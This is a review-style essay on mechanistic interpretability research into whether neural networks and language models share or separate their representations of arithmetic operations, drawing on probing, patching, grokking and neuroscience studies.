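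Naganna and colleagues found much more reuse across symbols, word problems and code, but they looked where reuse was most likely. They identified neurons only in the later layers and only from problems the model had solved, whereas De Varda and colleagues included wrong answers and neurons from all layers. The early layers have to process "quarantaquattro" differently from "44", even if the later layers then add the numbers in the same way.

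Trouble reading the number words could explain both the low overlap and the low accuracy. A model that cannot identify the number "quarantaquattro" refers to has nothing to pass to its addition neurons and will get the answer wrong. To test this, researchers could take the model's internal representations of the two numbers from the digit version of a problem and copy them into the Italian version, just before the addition. If the model then answered correctly, its addition mechanism would also work in Italian, and the failure would be in reading the words.

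## What makes a network separate two operations or share them?

Studying a finished language model reveals little about why it reuses one calculation and duplicates another. Researchers can learn more by training small networks on several operations under different conditions. Their experiments suggest that sharing depends on whether the operations have the same inputs and outputs, how mathematically similar they are, and how much spare capacity the network has.

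### The cost and benefit of overlap

Suppose a network stores a value $a$ for addition along a direction $u$ and a value $b$ for multiplication along a direction $v$. Both directions have length 1, and their cosine similarity is $c$. If the activation contains both values, a later layer that reads along $u$ gets

$$u \cdot (au + bv) = a + cb$$

The reading includes $c$ times the other task's value. With $a = 3$, $b = 7$ and $c = 0.2$, the layer gets $3 + 0.2 \times 7 = 4.4$ instead of 3. If the directions are orthogonal, $c = 0$ and the layer gets exactly 3.

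The later layer can correct for the overlap, which weakens this argument. Reading along $(u - cv)/(1 - c^2)$ also gives exactly $a$, but with more noise, because this vector has length $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ and amplifies random variation by that factor. The noise grows by only 2% at $c = 0.2$ but more than doubles at $c = 0.9$. Interference is therefore a good reason to keep the tasks' directions from being nearly parallel, but little reason to make them exactly perpendicular.

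The activation must also contain both values at once. A model that reads "3 + 4 =" does not need to compute the product, so $b$ can be zero and nothing interferes with addition.

Overlap has a second effect during training. Suppose a layer computes the output $w \cdot x$ from an activation $x$, and its output for an addition problem is too low by $e$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adds $\eta e x$ to the weights $w$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The output for a multiplication problem with activation $x'$ then changes by

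$$\eta e\,(x \cdot x') = \eta e\, c\, \lVert x \rVert \lVert x' \rVert$$

where $c$ is now the cosine similarity of the two activations. If it is zero, learning addition leaves multiplication alone. If it is positive and the multiplication output was also too low, one training step improves both. If the multiplication output was too high, the same step makes it worse. The overlap that lets tasks interfere also lets them learn from each other, so the best amount depends on how often they need the same correction.

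Tasks that depend on the same facts should often need the same correction during training. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* describes networks that learned many classification tasks based on a few underlying variables. The networks reliably developed representations of those variables that worked across tasks, even when only a fraction of the tasks were closely related to the variables. A number's size could be such a variable for addition, comparison and counting.

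### Networks with many tasks

The study of cognitive tasks that Hu and colleagues cite found both separation and sharing in the same network. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. In one network, the 256 units formed about 15 clusters. Most clusters served a process that several tasks needed rather than a single task.

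In two of the tasks, the network had to make a decision about one kind of stimulus and ignore another. Removing one group of units disabled the first task, removing another disabled the second, and removing a third impaired every decision task. The network therefore selected its input separately for each task but shared the step that made the decision. Llama answers month and hour questions in a similar way, with separate conversions before and after a shared addition.

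The number of clusters depended mostly on how the units responded to their input. When the units' activity had no upper limit, over 80% of the networks formed more than five clusters. When the activity levelled off at a maximum, about 80% formed only two, the fewest the analysis allowed. Both kinds of network learned all 20 tasks, so a network can keep tasks apart without giving them separate groups of neurons.

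Whether a network separates two tasks also depends on what the tasks demand. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks activated largely overlapping subspaces when the network received its instructions. The fifth task occupied a nearly orthogonal subspace. It presented the options one after another, so the network had to remember them.

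### How brains combine sharing with separation

Sharing a variable can limit what a later layer is able to read. Suppose a network has to judge whether 2 or 6 is a correct answer when the other number is 4. Let $s$ be +1 for 6 and −1 for 2, and let $t$ be +1 for greater-than and −1 for smaller-than. If the activation is $(s, t)$, the four cases form a square:

| Candidate | Task | $(s, t)$ | Correct? | $st$ |
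|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | greater-than | (1, 1) | yes | 1 |
| 2 | greater-than | (−1, 1) | no | −1 |
| 6 | smaller-than | (1, −1) | no | −1 |
| 2 | smaller-than | (−1, −1) | yes | 1 |

A layer that learned to read size in the greater-than task can also read it in the smaller-than task. But the two correct cases are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the incorrect ones. Adding a third value, $st$, makes the two groups separable. The first value still gives the size in both tasks, and the later layer can use the third to determine whether the answer is correct.

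In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues looked for this combination in monkeys. The monkeys learned to respond to four images under two sets of rules, and the rules changed without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After the first unexpected result following a change, the monkeys usually responded correctly to images they had not yet seen under the new rules. They seem to have inferred that the whole set had changed.

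Bernardi and colleagues trained linear decoders, which work like the probes in earlier sections, to identify the current set of rules from neural activity. They tested each decoder on combinations of image and reward that were not in its training data. The decoders succeeded in the hippocampus and in two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Linear decoders could also divide the conditions in many other ways using the same populations of neurons. A brain area can therefore represent a variable in a shared format and still keep the information that separates individual tasks.

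Interference is a more serious problem when the brain has to hold two things at once, such as the sound an animal is hearing and the one it has just heard. In *Rotational dynamics reduce interference between sensory and memory representations* (2021), Libby and Buschman recorded neurons in the auditory cortex of mice that were learning sequences of sounds. The neurons represented current sounds and remembered sounds along orthogonal directions. Some neurons kept the same preference as a sound became a memory, while others reversed theirs.

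A two-neuron example shows why this works. Suppose the neurons respond to one sound with (1, 1) and to another with (−1, −1). If only the second neuron's response changes sign in memory, the sounds are stored as (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The memory direction is then at right angles to the sensory direction, although both neurons contribute to each. The sign change also preserves the distance between the two sounds. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), Libby and Buschman's models needed fewer neurons and less energy with this mechanism than with the alternatives.

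Hu and colleagues propose something similar for numbers, with the same arrangement in a different subspace for each task. But the mouse needs the new sound and the old one at the same time. A language model solving one arithmetic problem needs only one operation, so there is less reason to rotate its representations of numbers.

Human arithmetic also provides some direct evidence. In *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022) found single neurons in the medial temporal lobe that respond selectively to addition or subtraction. *Recruitment of the premotor cortex during arithmetic operations by the monkey* notes that these responses do not depend on how the problem is written. In the hippocampus, the same neurons remained selective throughout a problem. In the nearby parahippocampal cortex, different addition neurons were active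 at different times during a single problem, which the University of Bonn compares to a calculator whose plus key keeps moving.

An earlier study, *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (2018), found number neurons in the same part of the brain, so the region contains signals for both numbers and operations. One group of neurons encoded the size of a set and a separate group encoded written numerals, and only the neurons for set size showed a distance effect. To test for a shared magnitude encoding, researchers would also have to check whether the number neurons respond the same way during addition and subtraction.

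Recordings alone cannot show that a neuron helps with a calculation. In the monkey study, neurons in the premotor cortex distinguished addition from subtraction, but the monkeys added with the right hand and subtracted with the left. Many of these neurons later encoded the movement, so some of the apparent arithmetic signal may have reflected preparation to move a hand.

### Specialisation and reuse

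Two operations can use all the same neurons and still depend on different weights, so *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) looks for modules among weights. It defines modularity by two properties. *Specialisation* means that a network uses different parts for very different functions, and *reuse* means that it uses the same part wherever the same function is needed. For example, a network that computes both $a \times b$ and $(c + d) \times e$ could use one multiplier for both products. The multiplier would then learn from twice as many examples and might handle a wider range of numbers.

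To find the weights used for an operation, Csordás and colleagues trained a network on the full task and froze it. They then trained a *mask*, which either keeps each weight or sets it to zero. They trained the mask to preserve performance on one operation, with a small penalty for each weight kept, so it tended to keep only the weights that the operation needed.

In the first experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, and an LSTM to add or multiply two two-digit numbers. A label specified the operation, and the network had to produce the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. In both networks, the operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which is evidence of some specialisation.

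Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, probably because the digits of a product interact more than those of a sum. This difference makes the amount of sharing hard to judge, because even if multiplication used all of addition's weights, the shared weights would be only 26% (1/3.8) of all the weights that either operation used. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set, which would give 100% in that case.

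The two networks failed differently when they had only the weights for the wrong operation. The feedforward network tended to ignore the label and perform the operation the mask had preserved, so it would answer 25 for 12 × 13. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its operations were more entangled.

### Learning the same sum twice

The second experiment tested whether a network would reuse the same adder for two sums. The network received four numbers and had to compute $a + b$ and $c + d$, again modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder could have handled both, especially since the feedforward network processed the two pairs in separate passes.

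Instead, the networks learned addition twice. The table shows their accuracy after Csordás and colleagues removed all the weights needed for one of the sums:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on $a + b$ | Accuracy on $c + d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for $a + b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for $c + d$ | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those for $a + b$ | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those for $c + d$ | 99% | 2% |

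This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function. A similar result for addition and multiplication in a language model would show that the operations depend on different parts of the model, but not that those parts calculate differently.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that shared inputs and outputs encourage weight sharing more than similar functions do. In the first experiment, different operations with the same inputs and outputs shared weights, mostly near the network's input and output. In the second, identical operations with separate inputs and outputs shared very few weights. They suggest that routing is the obstacle. To reuse one adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send each answer to the right output. The weights that do this routing also have to transform the data, and learning a second adder seems easier.

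The existing pair of experiments changes both the function and the connections. Adding two more experiments would separate their effects. One would give the same operation two labels, such as "plus" and "sum", with shared inputs and outputs. The other would test addition and multiplication with separate inputs and outputs.

Spare capacity may also matter. In a third experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. They trained it on one task after another and measured how many weights each task shared with earlier ones. The last layer, which had the lowest capacity, filled up first, and later tasks then had to share its weights.

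Language models are under more pressure to reuse operations than these small networks. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and all its tasks share one output vocabulary. "August" and "8" are different tokens, and so are "February" and "14", yet Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for month questions and plain sums. Separate inputs and outputs therefore do not always prevent reuse. One plausible reason is that a language model has so many tasks to learn that a second adder takes more capacity than routing both tasks through the same one.

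The same routing problem could explain why models use mostly different neurons for sums written in digits and sums written in Italian words. Sums are written in words less often than in digits, so training puts less pressure on the model to convert number words into a format that its existing adder can use.

### Three answers from one vector

Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained 15 small transformers, with between 315,000 and 2.2 million parameters, on addition, multiplication and $x^2 + y^2$, all modulo 97. Every answer is the remainder after division by 97, so 96 + 1 is 0. The networks differed in size and in *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the weights during training. They first memorised the training problems and only much later solved new ones, which is called *grokking*.

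The three tasks shared a transformer but had separate linear output layers, or heads. The input contained only the two numbers, with no label for the operation, so the network had to compute all three answers every time, and each head had to read its own answer from the same vector. The argument from interference applies here in full, unlike in a language model that has to answer only one question.

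Xu reports that the tasks have nearly orthogonal subspaces, with an average overlap of 0.06–0.12. To test whether they are separate, Xu removed directions associated with one task and measured the damage to each:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{damage to the task} - \text{average damage to the others}}{\text{damage to the task} + \text{average damage to the others}}$$

Selectivity was above 0.96 in every network. Removing ten directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10–35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other tasks by less than one point.

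Xu describes this as separation in "activation space", but the intervention changes the weights. For each task, it finds the directions in which the *gradient* varies most. The gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the error on that task fastest. The intervention then subtracts the component along those directions from the vector of all the network's final weights. It therefore changes the weights in directions that addition is especially sensitive to, which is different from removing the subspace where the network represents sums. Addition usually kept most of its accuracy after the intervention.

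The separate heads also make high selectivity easy to achieve. The weights in the addition head have no effect on the multiplication answer, so any damage to them is perfectly selective. Inside the shared transformer, selectivity was only 0.65–0.88. That is still fairly selective, but the gap from the headline figure of 0.96 is larger than the formula makes it look. At 0.96, the other tasks suffer 2% as much damage as the target, compared with 6% at 0.88 and 21% at 0.65.

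The overlap of 0.06–0.12 also needs a chance baseline. Xu gives none, so the figure does not show that training pushed the tasks apart. If each subspace has ten dimensions in an activation of 128 values, two random subspaces would overlap by 10/128, or about 0.08. If the subspaces instead lie among the thousands of weights in a layer, chance overlap would be close to zero, and 0.06 would be evidence of some sharing.

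The same problem affects the heads. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), a companion paper, Xu found that the weights of the three heads had cosine similarities between −0.01 and 0.008. Each head has 97 × 128 = 12,416 weights, and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine similarity about 0.009 above or below zero. The similarities also stayed near zero throughout training, so the heads probably started out orthogonal by chance.

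### Does every weight matrix serve every task?

Xu also concludes that every weight matrix contributes to all three tasks. For part of the evidence, Xu used singular value decomposition to split the change in each matrix during training into components. With only the 64 strongest components kept for every matrix in the shared transformer, average accuracy was between 3% and 87%, depending on the network. The tasks therefore depend on many weak components. But this test truncates all the matrices together, so it cannot show which tasks depend on a given matrix.

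The other evidence comes from the path that the weights took during training. Xu found that three to five principal components of this path usually recovered about 95% of the original accuracy, and that removing any one of the first three damaged all the tasks. These results are not very surprising. The path ends at the final weights, so the single direction from the initial weights to the final ones would recover the network exactly. Each large component mixes changes to many weights, so removing it would disturb all three tasks even if each weight served only one.

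Masks like those of Csordás and colleagues would be a better test, because a matrix could serve all three tasks while addition and multiplication used different weights within it. Leaving the separate heads out of the masks would also show how much of the separation lies in the shared transformer.

The companion paper has more direct evidence on whether the tasks help each other. Xu compared the two tasks' gradients during training. A positive cosine similarity means that a small step to improve one task also tends to improve the other. With strong weight decay, which keeps the weights small, the similarity between tasks was 0.24–0.38, compared with 0.77–0.84 for two batches of the same task. With half as much weight decay, the similarity between tasks was between −0.17 and 0.18. Addition and multiplication therefore helped each other when weight decay was strong, but sometimes interfered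 with each other when it was weaker.

### Multiplication as addition on a different circle

The mathematics of the two operations helps explain what they can share. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. Unlike Xu's networks, theirs received a label for the operation and used one output layer for all operations. The number embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors) used a few Fourier frequencies for addition, but used all frequencies about equally for multiplication, mostly as cosines.

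Furuta and colleagues then tested which parts of a network trained on one operation could be reused for another. They froze either the embeddings or the rest of the transformer and trained the remaining parts on the new operation. Embeddings from addition helped with subtraction but hindered multiplication, even with 90% of all possible problems in the training data. Frozen random embeddings did work, so the patterns learned for addition must have interfered. The rest of the transformer, however, transferred well between addition and multiplication in both directions.

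A standard fact about remainders offers an explanation. Modulo a prime number, multiplication is the same as addition once the numbers are in the right order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through every number except zero:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 6 by 4, a network can add their positions on the multiplication circle, 3 and 4, to get 7. The circle has six positions, so 7 is the same as position 1, which holds the number 3. This is correct because 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. On the addition circle, the neighbours of 3 are 2 and 4, while on the multiplication circle they are 1 and 2.

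The two operations can therefore use the same method for adding angles if their embeddings place the numbers in different orders. This would explain why the body transfers and the embeddings do not. It would also explain the frequencies, because a simple wave around the multiplication circle looks irregular when the numbers are in ordinary order, and its strength spreads equally over all non-zero frequencies. Multiplication may look complicated only because the analysis uses addition's circles. Furuta and colleagues did not work out the exact algorithm for multiplication, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

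Furuta and colleagues trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. It did not generalise from 30% of the possible problems, although that was enough for networks trained on any one of the operations. With more data it learned all three, but improved most slowly on multiplication. The network's embeddings combined the strong frequencies seen with addition alone and the even spread across frequencies seen with multiplication alone.

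In this network, the embedding of 3 is the same whatever the operation, so it has to contain the number's positions on both kinds of circle. A later layer can then read the positions it needs, so the network doesn't have to move the numbers into a new subspace for each task. Language models could do something similar, and an experiment that compared only the main directions of variation in each task might not distinguish this from moving the numbers into a new subspace.

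Other mixtures made learning easier. A network trained only on $a^2 + ab + b^2$, with 30% of the problems, did not generalise, but training it on $a^2 + b^2$ and $(a + b)^2$ as well helped. The network can apparently use the same features for related expressions, so the benefit of sharing outweighs the interference.

Multiplication needs further structure when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 15, for example, multiplying either 4 or 14 by 3 gives 12, whereas adding 3 to two different numbers always gives different results. No single circle can represent this kind of multiplication, because rotation keeps different positions distinct.

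*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied how one-layer transformers handle this problem, mainly modulo 165. The embeddings sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. With the numbers in each class suitably ordered, a few frequencies explained most of the variation. In the largest class, eight of 79 frequencies explained 97%. One attention head mainly distinguished the classes, while the other three carried finer information about the numbers within them.

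These patterns fit a network that first identifies the class of the product and then calculates within that class. Chen and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, since they did not ablate or patch any components. If this account is right, some of the separation between addition and multiplication comes from the operations themselves. The classes don't help with addition modulo 165, so even a network that used as few components as possible might form them only for multiplication.

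### Numbers without a size

Numbers in modular arithmetic have no ordinary magnitude. Modulo 97, repeatedly adding 1 to 0 eventually gives 96, and then 96 + 1 gives 0 again. If adding 1 always made a number larger, 0 would be larger than itself. Any ordering from small to large must therefore have at least one point where adding 1 gives a smaller number.

The networks trained on arithmetic modulo 97 and 165 also receive each number as an arbitrary token. Swapping the tokens for 3 and 80 throughout the data would not change the learning problem. A network may learn to arrange the numbers on circles where 3 is next to 4, but it gains nothing from encoding that 80 is larger than 3.

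These experiments can therefore show how networks separate the logic of different operations, but not whether the operations share a magnitude encoding. Language models may also share more between operations than these experiments suggest. Among ordinary positive numbers, larger operands give larger sums and products, and comparison depends entirely on order. A shared magnitude encoding would therefore be useful for all three tasks, an advantage that does not exist in modular arithmetic.

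Multiplication can even use the same steady encoding as addition if it is logarithmic. Because $\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$, a network could estimate the size of a product by adding the two factors' positions on a logarithmic line. These positions would be less convenient for sums, so a network that does both might benefit from two magnitude encodings.

Researchers could test whether learning comparison encourages a network to share an encoding of magnitude across other tasks. They would train two small networks with task labels and a single output vocabulary, one on ordinary sums, products and comparisons, and the other on only the sums and products. They would then measure the magnitude direction for each operation. If the directions for addition and multiplication were more similar in the network trained on comparisons, that would suggest that comparison encourages sharing.

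## Does the model use the geometry that researchers find?

Models use only part of the geometry in their activations, and the part differs between models. In both Gemma4-12B-it and Llama-3.1-8B, numbers lie on a similar circle according to their last digit. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) located a set of directions in each model that control the answers to arithmetic problems, then kept only the 11 closest to the Fourier features. Those 11 preserved about 84% of the control in Llama but only 23% in Gemma. When they steered along the Fourier features, the intended number became the top prediction 52% of the time in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is near chance.

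Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of two of the models that Hu and colleagues studied, also leaves some of its geometry unused. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* describes how the model represents numbers on a curve but compares them along a single direction. When the model copies the first number to the position of the second, it represents the first number along a new direction, nearly at right angles to that of the second. This keeps the two numbers distinct when the model has to hold both at one position.

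Some models do use a curved encoding. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes one that tracks how many characters it has written on a line. The evidence that the model uses this encoding comes from ablating it and replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another.

### Information that nothing reads

In the two-value example from the first section, a researcher can decode the task along v, but changing the value along v has no effect on a layer that reads only along u. Trained networks can contain a lot of information that can be decoded but isn't used. A token's starting vector stays in the residual stream whether or not later layers use it, and the MLPs apply the same weights at every position, including positions where the result is useless.

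Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a network uses the quantities that probes find in it. They trained three ten-layer transformers to give one digit of a number in another base. The input is a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30, and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 on the right. The answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

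For $N = 700$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the formula divides 700 by $16^1 = 16$ to get 43.75, which rounds down to 43. Dividing 43 by 16 leaves a remainder of 11, which is the answer.

The networks averaged 99.83% on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in their training data. If they follow the formula, they should compute its intermediate quantities in order, and linear probes suggested that they do. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity the best probe explained, compared with a linear formula that uses only $N$, $B$ and $D$:

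| Quantity | Where the probe worked best | Probe | $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | at the digit position $D$, layer 0 | 100% | 25% |
| $N/B^D$ | at $D$, layer 2 | 96% | 50% |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | at $D$, layer 2 | 96% | 50% |
| Answer | at the output, layer 9 | 94% | 33% |

Darade and Thorat then blocked the output positions, where the network writes its answer, from attending to $D$. Accuracy fell to 32%, so the network relies on the route from $D$ to these positions. Most of the information leaves $D$ before layer 2, since accuracy stayed at 91% when they blocked the route from layer 2 onwards but fell to 35% when they also blocked layer 1.

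To find out what the route carries, they replaced what the output positions read at $D$ with what they would have read there in another problem:

| The other problem has a different | Original answer | Other problem's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The quotient $N/B^D$ depends on all three inputs, so if the output positions used it, changing $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer. The answer did not change. The output positions read only the digit position from an activation that also contains the quotient.

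A search for a smaller circuit gave a similar result. With about 20% of the candidate attention links, the networks still reached 93.4% accuracy, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output by mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine them, so the networks may still compute a quotient there.

The probes also recovered many of these quantities from untrained networks, in some cases almost as accurately as from trained ones. The limited probing data may help explain why they did so well. It contained only ten bases, which gives fewer than 60 combinations of $B$ and $D$, and the same combinations appeared in the probes' training and test data. Each activation has 384 values, so a probe could have learned the right $B^D$ for each combination separately, without the network computing a power.

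These are small networks trained on a single task, so we cannot infer from them how common such unused quantities are in language models. But GPT-2 behaved similarly. Its greater-than answers hardly changed when Hanna and colleagues removed the components that put start years in order.

### The activation at the answer comes too late

Most of the activations that Hu and colleagues measured in the left-to-right models could not have affected the answer. In "The number after two is three", the model predicts "three" at "is", before it processes "three" itself. Erasing all the number geometry at "three" would therefore not change the probability of predicting "three".

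The same is true of their published examples for greater-than, smaller-than, predecessor, parity, primality and post-equal addition. The quantity sentence requires no calculation. Only the pre-equal versions of addition and multiplication, two of the eleven tasks, put the target before the answer. In "The product of 1 and 3 is 3", the model can use the first 3 to predict the second, so the geometry at the first 3 might matter.

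The activation at a supplied number can still influence later text, such as a sentence that refers back to the number. It could also help the model determine whether the statement is true. But this activation is poor evidence of how a model separates tasks while computing an answer.

Researchers could measure the activation at "is" instead. In Gemma, Juan and colleagues could decode the result of a calculation at earlier positions, but patching had the strongest effect at the last position before the answer. But the model is about to output a token at that position, so a successor prompt and an addition prompt that both lead to 3 may have similar activations only because the model is preparing the same output.

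### Models that can add but not check a sum

Separating two processes can prevent one from using the other's result. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. For example, a person with 5 apples gets 8 more, and the solution adds 5 + 8 and then gives a final answer. The error could be in the sum alone ("5 + 8 = 16", but a final answer of 13) or in both the sum and the final answer (16 in each).

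| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 41% |

A model got credit for a pair only if it classified both the faulty solution and its correct counterpart accurately, so random guessing would score 25%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored below that because it classified most of the repeated errors as valid. Yet all four models completed the sums correctly every time.

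The models seem to check whether two numbers match, not whether the sum is right. Bertolazzi and colleagues found "consistency heads" in the lower and middle layers, which attend strongly from the final answer to the result of the sum when the two numbers have the same digits. They copied the attention patterns of two to six of these heads from problems with a single error into problems with a repeated error. The models then detected many more of the repeated errors, although the researchers had to amplify the copied patterns about threefold.

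The correct sum becomes available too late for this check. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear probes could decode it only in the higher layers, well above the consistency heads in layers 12 and 13. A head in layer 12 can use only what earlier layers have computed, so it has no access to a result that appears in layer 20.

Bertolazzi and colleagues took Qwen's layer 22 activation at the first digit of the stated result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. This probably worked because Qwen processes numbers one digit at a time. After "5 + 8 = 1", it predicts 3, but the next token in the faulty solution is 6. The intervention puts the expected 3 at the same position as the 6, where the model can compare them. The gain was smaller in Llama-3.2-3B.

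Here the separation is between layers rather than subspaces, and it prevents the model from using the sum it computed. All four models have fewer than 4 billion parameters and had to judge the solution immediately. A larger model, or one that can redo the sum in writing first, may not have this problem.

### Moving a number from one network to another

If two tasks represent numbers in the same way, it should be possible to move a number from one to the other. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduces a method for testing this between separate networks. The method learns a rotation and a scale for each network that gather the number into a few coordinates. It then replaces those coordinates with those from another network and checks whether the receiving network behaves as if it had the new number.

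Grant trained small recurrent networks on one task each. In the basic counting task, a network receives between 1 and 20 objects and must produce the same number of responses. In one variant, the correct number of responses is the remainder when the count is divided by 4, and in another it is the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Every network solved its task almost perfectly, but number representations were not fully interchangeable between networks trained on different tasks.

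The clearest difference was between counting and arithmetic. Grant trained other networks on chains of additions and subtractions, such as 4 + 3 = 7, then 7 + 11 = 18. The first token gives the length of the chain, so a network must track both the number of operations left and the running total. The count from a counting network was interchangeable with the number of operations left, but less interchangeable with the running total. Restricting the total to 1 to 10, the range of the operations counter, reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it.

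Grant suggests that these networks use different types of number representation for counting and for arithmetic. This would make sense, because a counter changes by one at each step while a total can change by any amount. But the method allows only rotation and scaling, so swaps would also work poorly if one network spaced its numbers evenly and another spaced them logarithmically, even though both preserved the order. Grant also trained the networks separately, so they never had to share a representation. A single network that learned both tasks might represent numbers more uniformly.

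Grant's results also show that similarity scores can mislead. Standard measures, including CKA, suggested more similarity between recurrent networks and transformers on the counting task than the swaps did. The transformers recompute the count at every step, so, unlike in a recurrent network, a swapped count does not carry over to the next step.

### A patching test of the shared geometry

Researchers can test Hu and colleagues' proposal by patching. If a linear map turns one task's representations of numbers into another's, a number's representation from an addition prompt should work in a multiplication prompt once the map has transformed it.

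Suitable prompts would be "The sum of 3 and 4 is" and "The product of 3 and 4 is". The operation comes before the 3, so the activation there can depend on the task, and the model still needs the 3 to produce the answer. For each operation, researchers would find a subspace at this position that controls the first number. They would then fit a map $M$ from the addition subspace to the multiplication subspace, using perhaps 24 of the numbers from 1 to 30. To test it on two of the remaining numbers, 3 and 6, they would change the activation $h$ at the 3 in the product prompt to

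$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R_\times M R_+^\top (h'_+ - h_+)$$

where $h_+$ and $h'_+$ are the activations for 3 and 6 in addition prompts, and $R_+$ and $R_\times$ define the two subspaces, as $R$ does in distributed alignment search. Subtracting the two addition activations removes any constant vector that the task adds. If the map works, the answer changes from 12 to 24.

Suppose a model represents each number with two values, and size runs along u = (0.6, 0.8) for addition and v = (0.8, −0.6) for multiplication. In a multiplication prompt, the number 3 is 3v = (2.4, −1.8). The change from 3 to 6 under addition is 3u = (1.8, 2.4). Adding that change to the 3 in the multiplication prompt gives (4.2, 0.6), which a layer that reads along v still reads as 3. If a map that turns u into v is applied to the change first, 3u becomes 3v. The sum is then 6v, which the layer reads as 6.

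Researchers would compare this with two controls. One would add the change from the addition prompt without a map. The other would use a map fitted after shuffling the number labels on the multiplication activations.

| Without a map | Fitted map | Shuffled map | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | fails | Both tasks use largely the same directions |
| fails | works | fails | The tasks use the same arrangement in different directions, as Hu and colleagues propose |
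| fails | fails | fails | A linear map does not connect the numbers the two tasks use |
| either | works | works | The patch changes the answer for some other reason, so the test is invalid |

Copying a number from another multiplication prompt should work in every case. If it doesn't, the researchers have not found a subspace that the model uses. In Llama, patching sums into month questions worked without a map, which matches the first row.

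If an unrestricted linear map worked but a rotation with uniform scaling did not, the tasks would share less than Hu and colleagues suggest. Grant also found that a one-way map with unrestricted use of the source activations can succeed by drawing on information that the source network itself does not use.

Before searching for a subspace, researchers should confirm that replacing the whole activation changes the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports 4,300 places in six small language models where patching a learned subspace had a clear effect but replacing the whole activation did not. This can happen if the number varies only along one direction, u, but later layers read only along another, v. Replacing the whole activation for 3 with the one for 6 adds 3u, which has no effect. Patching only along the diagonal between u and v adds 1.5u + 1.5v, and the 1.5v has an effect.

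A further version could test whether tasks share the order of numbers or only their identities. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) describes a patch that gives a token another number's place in the order but leaves the token's identity unchanged. In a network that reports the largest number so far, giving a small number a larger number's place should make the network report the small number. If such a patch also worked between comparison and addition, the two tasks would share a magnitude encoding.

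### Addition and subtraction in text and images

Juan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Gemma. The model added or subtracted two numbers given as text or as an image, and the results ranged from 0 to 99. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions in layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. Patching along these directions produced the complete predicted answer 69–86% of the time.

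They then tested whether one combination's directions worked in another, and whether a fitted rotation with uniform scaling helped. The scores are shares of the effect that the second combination's own directions have, after correcting for random directions:

| What differs | Directions reused unchanged | Fitted rotation and scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 77% | 83% |
| Text or image | 53% | 91% |
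| Both | 38% | 81% |

Addition and subtraction therefore share most of the directions that control the answer at this point. Hu and colleagues' proposal fits the difference between text and images better than the difference between operations.

Even for text and images, the improvement from 53% to 91% is hard to interpret, because the fitted version applies the change along the second combination's own directions, which the search had optimised to control the answer there. Juan and colleagues also report that scaling without rotation recovers almost nothing, but this is a weak control because the search assigns coordinates arbitrarily. The first coordinate for text need not correspond to the first for images, even if both sets of directions span the same subspace. A better control would add the change from the text run directly to the residual stream of the image run.

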